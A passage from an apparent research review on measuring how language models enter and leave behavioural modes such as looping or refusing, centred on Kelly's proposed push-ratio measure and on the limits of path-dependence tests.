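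None of these experiments compared a looping model's own explanation of its loop with its activations. The closest evidence is a 2026 finding by Song and co-authors, cited by Barez and colleagues, that models predict their own temperature setting no better than another model's. Temperature often determines whether a loop continues. A model's explanation of its loop can suggest something to test, but it is weak evidence by itself.

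### The case for dynamical language

Kelly argues that researchers need terms such as "basin" and "threshold", despite the faults of the landscape picture. Accounts based on features and circuits trace how a model gets from an input to an output. In Kelly's view, they have no terms for how hard it is to enter a way of behaving, how hard it is to leave, or whether that depends on how the model got there. Accounts based on next-token probabilities, or on beliefs and intentions, also lack these terms.

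To fill it, Kelly proposes a measurement:

A = push needed to leave a mode / push needed to enter it

A mode is a way of behaving, such as refusing or writing at length, and the push is the strength of steering. If a strength of 2 makes a model start refusing and it takes 6 to make it stop, A is 3. Different causes of persistence should then give different results:

| Cause of persistence | Predicted A | How the model leaves |
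|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token probabilities | About 1 | Gradually |
| Training that favoured the mode | Above 1, but only for favoured modes such as refusal | Gradually |
| The model's own earlier text | Above 1 | Gradually |
| A basin in representation space | Above 1 for all kinds of mode | Suddenly, after resisting smaller pushes |

Kelly proposes this without reporting any measurements. The most relevant evidence the paper cites is a 2026 study by McKenzie and co-authors, in which large models that had been steered off a task sometimes returned to it while the steering was still on. A system near an attractor would do this, but a model that kept rereading its instructions might too, and Kelly accepts that this kind of explanation remains possible.

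Researchers can describe some of how models get stuck and unstuck without dynamical language. Simhi and colleagues' transition tables use ordinary probabilities to show how likely a model is to start or stop refusing. Kaplanski measured how much inserted text it takes to move a loop. Dynamical language helped suggest that kind of experiment, which is a good reason to keep it.

The proposed tests also cannot easily distinguish a basin from the effects of generating text. A model can leave a mode suddenly even when there is no basin, because it has to choose one token at a time. At temperature zero, a push has no visible effect until it changes a token. The rest of the text can then change too, as in Jaca and colleagues' paired runs.

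Kelly considers path dependence the strongest test. Two runs with matched contexts would reach the same state by different routes, and researchers would check whether one was harder to move from that state than the other. But if the texts and stored values are identical, the model will compute the same thing in both runs, so the test can't find a difference. If the texts are only similar, any difference in the result could come from the differences between them.

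One version of this experiment could work. Researchers could steer one run early on, leave another alone, and compare only pairs that ended up with exactly the same text. If one run was then harder to redirect, the difference would have to come from the stored values, and recomputing those values from the text should remove it.
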